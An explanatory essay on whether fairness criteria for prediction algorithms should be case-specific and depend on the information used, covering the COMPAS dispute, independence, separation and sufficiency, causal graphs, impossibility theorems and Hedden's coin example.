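# Should fairness criteria for algorithms depend on the case and on the information a predictor uses?

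## Background: predictors, fairness criteria and causal graphs

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer-made predictions about people, and the decisions based on them, are fair to those people. Lenders use such predictions to decide who gets credit, employers to sort job applications, and courts to help decide who stays in jail before trial. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness tests for these systems. Each of the best-known tests is a single formula that uses the predictions and the record of what later happened to calculate a rate for each group. The system counts as unfair if the rates differ. Researchers disagree about whether any one formula can work in every case. Some think the right test depends on the case and on what information the system uses.

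### The variables in a loan decision

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The features, X, are the things the bank knows about her, such as her credit rating and the interest rate on the loan. A predictor is a rule that turns the features into a prediction or score, R, which might be "will repay" or a number such as 0.8. The outcome, Y, is whether she repays, as later recorded by the bank, with Y = 1 for repayment and Y = 0 for default. The sensitive attribute, A, is the group membership at issue, such as race or sex, and may or may not be one of the features. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom Y = 1. If 60 out of 100 applicants in a group repay, the base rate is 60%.

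For an applicant chosen at random, A, X, R and Y are random variables, so a fairness criterion can be a statement about their probabilities. Such statements leave out a good deal. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that these formulas take the available decisions as given. A formula can be used to check whether a bank hands out loans evenly, but not whether the bank should have offered longer terms or lower interest instead of a flat yes or no.

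### The COMPAS dispute

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of this literature to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that many American states and localities use for decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software scores their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores for Broward County, Florida, matched them to criminal records, and checked who was arrested again within two years.

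ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) had such a score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

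The 45% and 23% are false positive rates. A false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome (here, those who did not reoffend) for whom the system predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead describes it as a share of everyone with a positive prediction. On ProPublica's counts, that version gives 37% for black defendants and 41% for white ones, so the rate is higher for white defendants rather than black defendants. Under the standard definition, the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome for whom the system predicted its absence.

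Northpointe replied that among people with a higher-risk label, about the same proportion reoffended whatever their race. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this, with 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants in that group reoffending. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made the same argument in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, though they said they were not advocating for COMPAS itself. In their reanalysis, 29% of low-risk white defendants and 35% of low-risk black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium risk, and 73% and 75% for high risk. They concluded that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. The base rates differed a lot (39% for white defendants, 52% for black), but they considered that gap a fact about the defendants and the justice system that had no bearing on whether the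 test was biased.

They also objected that ProPublica had reduced the tool's three levels to two. This objection helps their case less than they hoped. When they counted only high scores as positive predictions, the false positive rates fell to 5% and 14%, but the ratio between the groups' rates rose from about two to nearly three.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a data-processing error that raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the share of people with each label who went on to reoffend, the kind of figure Northpointe's side relied on, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. The evidence of unequal error rates is therefore more reliable than the exact reoffending rates for each label, which need some caution.

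ProPublica stood by its story. It granted that the tool might look informative and unbiased to the judges who use it, but replied that the tool looks very different to defendants, especially those wrongly marked as future criminals. By then the two sides were mostly arguing about which conditional probability matters.

### Three output-only criteria

The same pattern can be checked by hand in a small table of 160 invented loan applicants, half in group a and half in group b.

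| Group | Prediction | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | will repay | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| a | will default | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| b | will repay | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| b | will default | 15 | 45 | 60 |

Independence holds when predictions have the same distribution in every group. This is written R ⊥ A, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". For yes-or-no predictions, independence is usually called demographic parity, and it requires that P(R = 1 | A = a) = P(R = 1 | A = b). In the table, 40 of the 80 people in group a (50%) are predicted to repay, compared with 20 of the 80 in group b (25%), so independence fails.

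Independence is calculated without using outcomes. This is useful if nobody trusts the recorded outcomes, but it is also the criterion's weakness. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The company satisfies independence, yet the second group ends up with a worse track record.

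Separation holds when, among people with the same outcome, predictions are distributed alike in every group. This is written R ⊥ A | Y and read "R is independent of A given Y". For yes-or-no predictions, separation is called equalized odds and requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Among people who repaid, 10 of 40 in group a were predicted to default, a false negative rate of 25%, compared with 15 of 30 in group b, or 50%. Among people who defaulted, 10 of 40 in group a were predicted to repay, a false positive rate of 25%, compared with 5 of 50 in group b, or 10%. Separation fails because both rates differ between the groups.

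Whether false positives or false negatives harm the people being assessed depends on which outcome counts as positive. Here the positive outcome is repayment, so a false negative harms a reliable borrower, who gets no loan. With COMPAS the positive outcome is a new arrest, so a false positive harms someone who is wrongly predicted to be arrested again.

Separation is appealing partly because a perfect predictor, one with R = Y for everybody, always satisfies it. The same predictor violates Independence whenever base rates differ between groups. Separation also draws attention to who is harmed by a predictor's mistakes, which accuracy figures do not show.

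Sufficiency, written Y ⊥ A | R, holds when people with the same prediction have the same distribution of outcomes in every group. Among people predicted to repay, 30 of 40 in group a and 15 of 20 in group b repaid, which is 75% in both groups. Among people predicted to default, 10 of 40 in group a and 15 of 60 in group b repaid, which is 25% in both groups. The groups' repayment rates match for each prediction, so sufficiency holds exactly.

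Calibration by group is closely related to sufficiency, but it also requires the score to equal the probability of the outcome. In each group, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 must have the outcome. A COMPAS score of 7 isn't a probability, so it can't be calibrated in this sense, but it can satisfy sufficiency. Barocas and colleagues prove that any score that satisfies sufficiency can be made calibrated just by relabeling its values. They also show that ordinary machine learning tends to produce calibration by group even when it isn't an explicit goal. A standard model that they trained to predict income from US census data was very nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups in the data.

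The invented bank can truthfully say that its predictions mean the same thing for everyone, yet a reliable borrower from group b was twice as likely to be turned away as a reliable borrower from group a. Mitchell and colleagues associate separation, which groups people by what they actually went on to do, with the position of the people being assessed. They associate sufficiency, which groups people by their prediction, with the position of the decision-maker, who has only the prediction when deciding. When base rates differ, as they do here (50% and 37.5%), no imperfect predictor can satisfy both criteria.

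All three criteria are output-only, meaning that they use only A, R and Y and ignore the basis of the prediction. The term in the literature is "oblivious", though Mitchell and colleagues also use it for tests that take the recorded features into account. Observational criteria are this wider kind, and may use the values of X but assume nothing about what causes what. An information-based criterion also depends on what the features mean, where they come from, or whether their use is acceptable.

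### Fairness through unawareness

A simpler remedy, and the one most people think of first, is to remove race or sex from the inputs. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. The dispute over COMPAS arose even though race is not among its inputs.

The other features encode the attribute. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they wrote. One such feature reveals little, but a browsing history contains many, and together they allow a fairly accurate guess at someone's sex. If a developer deletes an attribute that a predictor was using and retrains it, the new predictor will use the same information from the remaining features and behave much like the old one. This can happen even with data that doesn't seem to be about group membership. Barocas and colleagues imagine a start-up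 that predicts income from DNA, and its predictor can beat random guessing because DNA reflects ancestry, which correlates with income. Researchers have predicted sex from photographs of the retina with very high accuracy.

Unawareness is a weak criterion. Formally, it amounts to R ⊥ A | X, meaning that predictions for people with identical features do not vary with their group. Any predictor that is a fixed function of X satisfies this condition, whatever X contains, so a bank that lent on the basis of surname alone would satisfy it.

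Deleting the attribute can also do harm. Some medicines work differently in ways that correlate with race, so a dosing rule that had to be uncorrelated with race could harm patients. ProPublica found that in Broward County, 47.5% of women with a high-risk COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same label, so the label overstated women's risk relative to men's. Making the score mean the same thing for both sexes requires taking sex into account. Northpointe had a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

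### Causal graphs

If the content of the features matters, it helps to have a way of writing down where each one comes from. A causal graph does that with arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second, and no chain of arrows may loop back to its start. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, give a loan example whose graph fits on one line:

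hair colour ← race → credit rating → repayment ← interest rate

These arrows are assumptions that the bank's records alone usually can't confirm, because the same data usually fit several graphs with arrows pointing in different directions.

In this graph, credit rating is a mediator because the influence of race on repayment passes through it. An analyst who conditions on credit rating, which means comparing only people with the same rating, blocks the path between race and repayment. Race then gives no further information about repayment.

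Race is a common cause of hair colour and credit rating, so hair colour correlates with credit rating and, through it, with repayment. Dyeing a person's hair would not change their chance of repaying. The correlation disappears among people of the same race, so conditioning on a common cause also blocks the path.

Repayment is a collider because arrows from both credit rating and interest rate point to it. A path through a collider, by contrast, is blocked to begin with, and conditioning on the collider opens it. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits anyone with high academic ability, high sporting ability, or both. With invented numbers, suppose that 25 of 100 applicants are good at both, 25 only at academic work, 25 only at sport, and 25 at neither. The two abilities are unrelated among applicants, since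 half of those with high academic ability are good at sport and so are half of those without it. The university admits 75 applicants and rejects the 25 who are good at neither. Among admitted students, half of those with high academic ability are good at sport (25 of 50), compared with all of those without it (25 of 25). Selecting on admission, which is the collider here, has created a negative link between the two abilities.

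The same thing happens with loans. Among people who repaid, those with poor credit ratings tend to have had low interest rates. Since race influences credit rating, race and interest rate are also linked in this group. Separation compares people with the same outcome, so it conditions on the collider, repayment.

A path is blocked if it contains a mediator or common cause that one conditions on, or a collider that one does not condition on (nor on anything downstream of it). If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent. If a path is open, they are normally dependent, but the effects along two open paths can cancel. Suppose A raises one quantity by 3 and another by 2, and the outcome is minus twice the first plus three times the second. A's effects on the outcome are then −6 and +6, which sum to zero. Such exact cancellation rarely happens by accident.

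The notation P(Y | do(X = x)) means the probability of Y if somebody sets X to x, which removes the arrows that normally lead into X in the causal graph. This can differ from P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y among people who happen to have X = x.

### The 2019 claim

Baer and colleagues, three statisticians at Cornell University, drew such graphs for several situations and worked out what each output-only criterion would permit in them. They found these criteria unsatisfactory and concluded that fairness criteria should be "case-specific and sensitive to the nature of the information the algorithm processes".

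They base this on two existing criticisms. The first is that tests of outputs overlook the information behind a prediction, which is what many ordinary ideas of fairness are about. A procedure that most people would call fair can have the same combination of outputs and outcomes as one they would call unfair. The second is that the tests conflict, so looking reasonable is not enough to make any one of them the universal measure.

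They also guess at why the field came to rely on such tests. ProPublica had the scores, the defendants' race and criminal histories, and the later arrests, but not the features that COMPAS used or the formula that combined them. Comparing error rates was about the best anyone could do with that data, and many of the data sets that researchers used afterwards lacked the same information. If the guess is right, output-only criteria became popular partly because outsiders had limited data, which is no reason to use them when the features can be inspected.

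The claim has two parts, that fairness criteria should depend on the case and that they should depend on the information a predictor uses, and a person could accept either one alone. A regulator might choose among output-only criteria case by case, using Independence for job advertisements and Sufficiency for loans, without ever looking at a feature. Someone else might apply one rule about information to every system, such as that only things within a person's control may influence a prediction. The conflict between output-only criteria means that no one can satisfy them all at once, but a person could still pick one and use it everywhere. The criticism that these criteria miss the basis of a prediction is harder to answer, because if a fair and an unfair procedure can produce identical figures, no output test can tell them apart, however well it fits the case.

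## Two cases that a test of outputs cannot tell apart

A fair and an unfair procedure can produce identical figures. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds as a test for discrimination and also showed a limit of such tests. They constructed two scenarios that most people would judge differently and proved that the predictions, outcomes and group memberships have the same joint distribution in both.

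### A driving record and an income

In Scenario I, an insurer wants to predict who is a safe driver. Half the applicants belong to group 1 and half to group −1. The outcome Y is 1 for a safe driver and −1 for an unsafe one. In group 1, 88% of drivers are safe, compared with 12% in group −1. Real groups rarely differ this much, but the argument doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

The insurer also has a number for each applicant's driving record, X2, which equals Y plus random noise. Safe drivers' records average 1 and unsafe drivers' records average −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Among safe drivers, the distribution of records is the same in every group, and the same is true among unsafe drivers. A score based on the record alone therefore satisfies separation, and most people would probably call it fair.

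The insurer can predict better by also using group membership. Before the insurer sees the record, the odds that a driver is safe are exp(2A) to 1, which is about 7.4 to 1 in group 1 and 1 to 7.4 in group −1. A record of X2 multiplies those odds by exp(2·X2). The odds become exp(2(A + X2)) to 1, so the prediction depends on A and X2 only through their sum, R\* = A + X2. The probability that the driver is safe is 1/(1 + exp(−2R\*)).

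Two drivers with the same middling record, X2 = 0, get different scores only because they belong to different groups. The driver from group 1 has a score of 1 and a probability of 0.88, while the driver from group −1 has a score of −1 and a probability of 0.12. To match the first driver's score, the second would need a record of 2, and two points is the entire gap between the average safe driver and the average unsafe one. Hardt and colleagues compare this to profiling. A feature that reveals group membership, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home, would have the same effect.

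In Scenario II, a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. The probability of repayment depends only on income, X3, and equals 1/(1 + exp(−2·X3)). The bank measures income on a scale where 0 means an even chance of repaying. Incomes are higher in group 1, but once the bank knows an applicant's income, knowing the group adds nothing. The best possible score is therefore income alone, R\* = X3, which gives applicants with the same income the same score.

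| Scenario | Group | What the predictor uses | Score R\* | Probability that Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | record 0, plus group | 1 | 0.88 |
| I | −1 | record 0, plus group | −1 | 0.12 |
| II | 1 | income 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| II | −1 | income −1 | −1 | 0.12 |

### Why the figures match

Suppose an auditor sees only A, R\* and Y for each person. Three things determine the joint distribution of these variables: the size of each group, the distribution of scores within each group, and the probability of the outcome given the score and the group.

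The group sizes are equal in both scenarios. In Scenario I, a driver in group 1 has a score of 1 + Y + noise, so scores are spread around 2 for the 88% who are safe and around 0 for the 12% who are not. In Scenario II, Hardt and colleagues give incomes in group 1 that same distribution, with 88% of them spread around 2 and 12% around 0. They treat group −1 the same way, with 12% around 0 and 88% around −2. The probability that Y = 1 given R\* is 1/(1 + exp(−2R\*)) for both groups in both scenarios. Since the group sizes, the score distributions within each group and the probabilities of Y all match, the joint distributions match too.

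An output-only criterion is calculated from this joint distribution, so it must give the same result for the insurer and the bank, whatever formula it uses and however much data is collected. If both give a positive prediction to everyone with a score above 0, then in both scenarios 92% of group 1 and 8% of group −1 get a positive prediction, and independence fails. Separation also fails, because the figures are 98% and 50% among people with the positive outcome, and 50% and 2% among people with the negative outcome. Sufficiency holds for the full score in both scenarios. An auditor who relies on separation must therefore object to both the insurer's use of group membership and the bank's use of income, while one who relies on sufficiency must accept both.

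The match also includes the best score that satisfies separation. In Scenario I this score is X2, the driving record alone, so enforcing separation makes the insurer stop using group membership. In Scenario II it is X3 − A, so the bank has to start using group membership, subtracting 1 from every income in group 1 and adding 1 to every income in group −1. Two borrowers with an income of 0, one from each group, are equally likely to repay, but their adjusted scores are −1 and 1. Hardt and colleagues call this a form of "corrective discrimination".

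This matters only to someone who thinks the two cases differ in fairness, and the proof doesn't show that they do. A strict actuary might call both scores fair because both are as accurate as possible. Someone who thinks nobody should lose out because their group is poorer might call both unfair. Either of them could keep using an output test without contradiction. But anyone who objects to the insurer and not to the bank, which seems to be the more common reaction, must be basing the distinction on something other than A, R and Y.

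### Recording the features

Giving the auditor the features as well doesn't help much, as Hardt and colleagues show. In both scenarios, the full table has columns for A, Y, X1, X2 and X3, where X1 is the same as A and X3 is the sum of X1 and X2. In Scenario I the insurer measured X2 and could have calculated X3 by addition. In Scenario II the bank measured X3 and could have calculated X2 by subtraction. The rows look the same either way, so the auditor can't tell from them which column was measured and which was calculated.

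Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, proved that the match holds with the features included, as part of a theorem about acceptable and unacceptable influences of group membership. They also redrew the two scenarios as causal graphs. With the names used here, the main arrows are:

Scenario I: group → safe driving → record → score, with a second arrow from group → score

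Scenario II: group → income → repayment, with income → score

To decide between these graphs, the auditor needs someone to explain what the columns mean and which variables influence which. If the X3 column holds incomes from tax returns, and income affects repayment, then the bank's story is right. Reading the predictor's code can't replace this explanation, because the insurer could add group membership to the record in advance, store the sum as "adjusted record", and give the predictor only that column. The code would then show a single input, without revealing that it includes group membership.

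Researchers can use software to estimate causal graphs from data, but the results depend heavily on the method. *Causal Humility* (2026) compares three standard methods on UCI Adult, a widely used data set about people's incomes. The graphs differ in the number and direction of their arrows and in how attributes such as race connect to salary. One method left much of this structure unresolved. The paper warns that finding no path from race to salary with one method is much weaker evidence than it sounds, since it doesn't show that race has no influence.

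### Does the match depend on a coincidence?

A technical objection to the whole construction is that Scenario I requires the effects along two paths between group membership and safe driving to cancel exactly, since the two are independent among drivers with the same score. One path is the direct influence of group membership on safe driving. The other runs through the score, which is a collider, and is open because the comparison conditions on the score.

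They do cancel. Among drivers with a score of 1, those from group 1 have a record of 0 and those from group −1 have a record of 2. Drivers from group 1 start with odds of 7.4 to 1, and their record leaves the odds unchanged. Drivers from group −1 start with odds of 1 to 7.4, but their excellent record multiplies the odds by about 55, which also gives 7.4 to 1.

A causal graph is faithful to a distribution when no such cancellation hides a connection. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume faithfulness, and the usual defence is that an exact cancellation would have probability zero if effect strengths were random. Kilbertus and colleagues concede that the two scenarios can match only if faithfulness fails. A critic could therefore dismiss the example as one that will never occur in practice.

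Their reply is that such failures arise naturally when people design predictors. I think this is right, at least for the best score.

If drivers from one group were safer than drivers from the other with the same score, the score would be missing predictive information, and the insurer could improve it by changing the weight on group membership. The insurer can keep improving the score this way until the difference is gone, so the cancellation results from seeking the most accurate score, not from luck. Baer and colleagues call exact cancellation unusual, but they make the same exception for variables that somebody has carefully constructed to produce it.

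Engineers routinely build systems like this. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, discusses control systems such as cruise control. Hills and the engine both affect the car's speed, but the engine compensates for the hills. In his simulation of a simple controller, the controlled quantity had a correlation of only 0.002 with the controller's output and 0.043 with the outside disturbance, although both influence it directly. These correlations stay near zero when the system's settings change slightly.

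The argument from zero probability is also weaker than it looks. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* compares exact cancellations to rational numbers, which have zero total length on the number line but come up often because people don't choose numbers at random. Near-cancellations cause the same problem when data are limited, and *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) shows that they can be surprisingly common.

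Real predictors are never quite the best possible, so a large enough data set might reveal a small remaining link between group and outcome among people with the same score. This would rule out Scenario II as described, but it wouldn't make output tests sufficient. The bank might still use only income while group membership also affects repayment through something the bank can't see, such as family wealth. A graph with arrows from group to income, from group to repayment and from income to repayment can fit any joint distribution of A, R and Y without any cancellation. The conclusion about output tests therefore doesn't depend on a failure of faithfulness, although the exact match between the two original scenarios does.

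### Output tests as warning signs

Hardt and colleagues still propose using equalized odds to find possible problems that somebody should then investigate. They point out that going beyond outputs requires subjective judgements or causal assumptions about particular features. In their view, the test's result doesn't prove that a predictor is fair or unfair. The philosopher Will Fleisher similarly treats fairness criteria as evidence. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) makes a related point. It distinguishes finding a disparity from understanding why it exists, and argues that criteria based on association can't explain a disparity even with unlimited data.

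Finding a disparity is still useful. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and found that, with the usual cut-off of 620, among people who did not default, black people were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people. They also found that the scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for white people. A lender can't tell from these figures whether the features, the data or something else is responsible, but they give it good reason to find out, and to look for information that predicts better for the groups with less accurate scores.

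A test can support a firmer conclusion if it is combined with explicit causal assumptions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses a famous case from 1973, when the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of male and 35% of female graduate applicants. An earlier analysis had found no significant difference within departments and attributed the overall gap to women's tendency to apply to departments that were harder to get into. If no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of department and the admission decision, a difference between the sexes within a department would show that sex affected decisions.

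Equal admission rates for men and women would not show that sex had no effect on the decisions. Imagine a department that tosses a coin for each applicant. On heads it admits men and rejects women, and on tails it does the reverse. Both sexes have a 50% admission rate, yet every applicant would have got the opposite result from the same toss if their sex had been different. Bhadane and colleagues use a similar example to show why passing the test leaves the question open. They then drop the assumption about unrecorded influences, since technical skill, for instance, could affect both where people apply and whether they get in. This requires a weaker test, which the data from Berkeley's six largest departments pass easily. They conclude that these data cannot settle whether the admissions were fair.

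## Conflicts between output criteria, and the case for keeping one everywhere

An auditor who uses output tests as warning signs will often get conflicting warnings, because sufficiency and separation generally can't both hold when base rates differ. The auditor could choose a criterion to suit each case, but several philosophers have defended the view that one criterion may be right everywhere and the others mistaken.

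### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the conflict for yes-or-no predictions from a single equation. It relates a group's base rate, p, to its false positive rate (FPR), its false negative rate (FNR) and its positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive predictions that prove right:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

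The equation follows from counting. In a group of 300 people with a base rate of 0.5, 150 have the outcome. A predictor with a false negative rate of 0.3 correctly flags 105 of them. If the PPV is 0.6, these 105 are 60% of all positive predictions, so the total is 175 and 70 are wrong. Those 70 are among the 150 people without the outcome, so the false positive rate is 70/150, or about 0.47.

A second group of 300 has a base rate of 0.3 and the same PPV and false negative rate. The predictor identifies 63 of the 90 people who have the outcome. It makes 105 positive predictions, of which 42 are wrong. Since 210 people do not have the outcome, the false positive rate is 42/210, or 0.20.

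Among people with the outcome, the predictor identifies the same share in both groups, and its positive predictions are equally likely to be correct. But someone without the outcome is more than twice as likely to get a false positive in the first group as in the second. As long as PPV and FNR are equal across the groups, the ratio between their false positive rates equals the ratio between their values of p/(1 − p), where p is a group's base rate. Redesigning the predictor cannot change that ratio. In the COMPAS data, where Chouldechova puts the base rates at 51% and 39%, it would be about 1.6.

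The conflict disappears if base rates are equal or if the predictor is perfect. The equation also allows a third exception, which summaries of the result tend to leave out. A predictor could make no false positives and miss the same share of people with the outcome in both groups. Its PPV would be 1 and its error rates would be equal across groups, but it would still violate sufficiency, which also covers negative predictions. If it missed 30% of the people with the outcome in each of the groups above, 23% of those with a negative prediction in the first group would have the outcome, compared with 11% in the second.

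Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. Their three conditions were calibration within each group, equal average scores across the two groups for people with the outcome (balance for the positive class), and equal average scores across the groups for people without it (balance for the negative class). The two balance conditions extend equal error rates to scores. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

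A short calculation shows why. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. In a calibrated group the scores average out to the base rate, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p. This rearranges to:

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Balance requires both groups to have the same x and the same y. If their base rates differ, this is possible only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The calculation doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to software's scores.

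Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but don't guarantee that a useful predictor will satisfy them. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a score that assigns everyone the base rate, which satisfies all three conditions but doesn't distinguish between people.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves a more general impossibility result for any single output. If every combination of group and outcome is possible at every score, the score can satisfy both sufficiency and separation only if group membership is independent of the score and outcome together, which implies equal base rates. The paper avoids this conflict by having the system produce two outputs and constraining the pair.

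### How much conflict there is in practice

Few people need error rates to match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) point out that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. Through mathematical analysis and experiments on five real data sets, they found that if small gaps are allowed, many models can nearly equalize FPR, FNR and PPV, even when base rates differ moderately.

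Chouldechova's equation shows how this can happen. A predictor with a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1 has a false positive rate of 10% in a group with a base rate of 0.5, and 6.7% in a group with a base rate of 0.4. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximate agreement is possible only near one of the two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. This example is fairly near both, since the predictor is accurate and the base rates are close.

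Bell and colleagues also found that a tight limit on resources, such as having few loans to give out, can make more models feasible. This finding needs some caution, because selecting few people makes both groups' false positive rates small without making them more alike in proportion. Suppose a programme selects 50 of 1,000 people from a group with a base rate of 0.5, and 30 of 1,000 from a group with a base rate of 0.3. If 60% of the selections are right in each group, the false positive rates are 4% and 1.7%. The gap is well within a five-point tolerance, but the first rate is still 2.3 times the second, as in the example with 300 people.

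Developers can also create one of the exceptions by resampling the data until base rates match. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes how Sariola and colleagues tried this with hiring data. The groups then appeared to be at parity on the traditional measures, but the team still found a gap of about 10% using data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications from different groups.

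*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) reports much more disagreement between measures in face recognition. The study tested two models, FaceNet and ArcFace, on judging whether two photographs show the same person. The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public data set without demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names (A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z). The study compares accuracy, FPR and FNR with a "Fairness Disagreement Index". For each pair of measures, the index averages the differences between the groups' rescaled values and between their ranks, weighted equally. Zero means complete agreement. As the threshold for declaring a match rose, the index fell from 1.14 to 1.10 for FaceNet and from 1.05 to 0.99 for ArcFace. Alsayed concludes that reporting a single measure is not enough.

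The conclusion is sensible, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. In Alsayed's results for each group at one threshold, the groups rank in the same order from best to worst on all three measures. Accuracy falls from 90% in the first group to 83% in the last, while FPR rises from 5% to 10% and FNR from 3% to 6%. The published formula doesn't reverse either scale to account for the fact that high accuracy is good but high error rates are bad. As published, it gives an index of about 0.91 for these results, compared with about 0.02 when accuracy is reversed. Much of the reported disagreement may therefore come from the direction of the scales.

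The results are also inconsistent. Accuracy is a weighted average of 1 − FPR and 1 − FNR, so a group with error rates of 5% and 3% must have an accuracy between 95% and 97%, not 90%. Because the study uses names rather than demographic groups and leaves out calibration, it tests neither demographic bias nor the conflict that Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. proved. Their proofs are a much better reason to report more than one measure.

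### Hedden's coins and rooms

A universalist can accept the proofs by keeping one criterion and dropping its rivals. Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that, of eleven well-known output criteria, only calibration within groups might be necessary for fairness. He takes a predictor that is clearly fair and checks which criteria it violates. No fair predictor can violate a necessary criterion, so one example is enough to rule a criterion out as necessary.

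Real predictors are too controversial to serve as the example, so Hedden uses coins. Each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5, ignoring the room. The label is obviously the right information to use, the room has no influence on it, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well.

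Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads in exactly the proportions on their labels. In room A, 9 of the 12 and 1 of the 8 get heads. In room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the second 10 do. Half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

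| What the criterion compares | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that prove right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that prove right | 87.5% | 60% |
| FPR divided by FNR | 3 | 1 |
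| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people with a heads prediction | 60% | 50% |
| Heads predictions per actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

All ten comparisons fail, although nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have a probability of heads closer to 0.5. This pattern is related to infra-marginality.

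The scores are calibrated in both rooms because each one is the coin's actual chance of landing heads. Of the people with a score of 0.75, 75% get heads, and moving them to the other room would not change their chances. The yes-or-no predictions are not equally reliable in both rooms because they group different scores together. A heads prediction covers coins labelled 0.75 in room A and 0.6 in room B, so it is more reliable in room A. Chouldechova had already noted that applying a threshold to a calibrated score can produce unequal PPVs.

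Hedden then replaces the coins with people who may or may not do something, such as default on a loan. Suppose a score gives each person's true probability of default, and some people have riskier features because of past injustice. If people go to the two rooms at random, the same ten criteria can fail. How people came by their features may be unfair, but the predictor isn't unfair to anyone because of their room.

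Hedden supports calibration because he thinks a score should be equally good evidence about everyone. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of default for one group and a 50% chance for another, a lender would have to interpret it differently for each group. That seems to him to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

The example refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. But Hedden calls the predictor fair because the label is relevant and the room doesn't influence it. These are facts about the predictor's information, and the table doesn't contain them. If an organizer had deliberately given room B the coins that are hard to predict, every figure would be the same, and the people in room B might have a complaint. The leading argument for a universal output criterion therefore starts from a judgement about information.

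Hedden also doesn't claim that calibration is sufficient for fairness. The invented bank with base rates of 50% and 37.5% could give every applicant in group a a score of 0.5 and every applicant in group b a score of 0.375. The scores would be calibrated, even though the bank would be judging applicants only by their group. Hedden considers a similar case in which the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. Calibration then requires a score that depends on the room. If he had to choose between calibration and ignoring group membership, he would be inclined to keep calibration. This is reasonable when all the coins in a room are identical, but bank applicants in the same group differ from one another.

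### People and coins

Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi accept Hedden's argument about the coins but deny that it covers most machine learning. Hertweck (2023), in a summary of their paper *People are not coins*, distinguishes predictions that use data from one person from predictions that use data from many. A researcher can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a lender can't watch one applicant take out a thousand loans, so it must predict her behaviour from that of people who resemble her. Viganò and her colleagues argue that such predictions are sometimes permissible, for instance to prevent a greater harm, but must then be fair, which might require equal error rates or another criterion.

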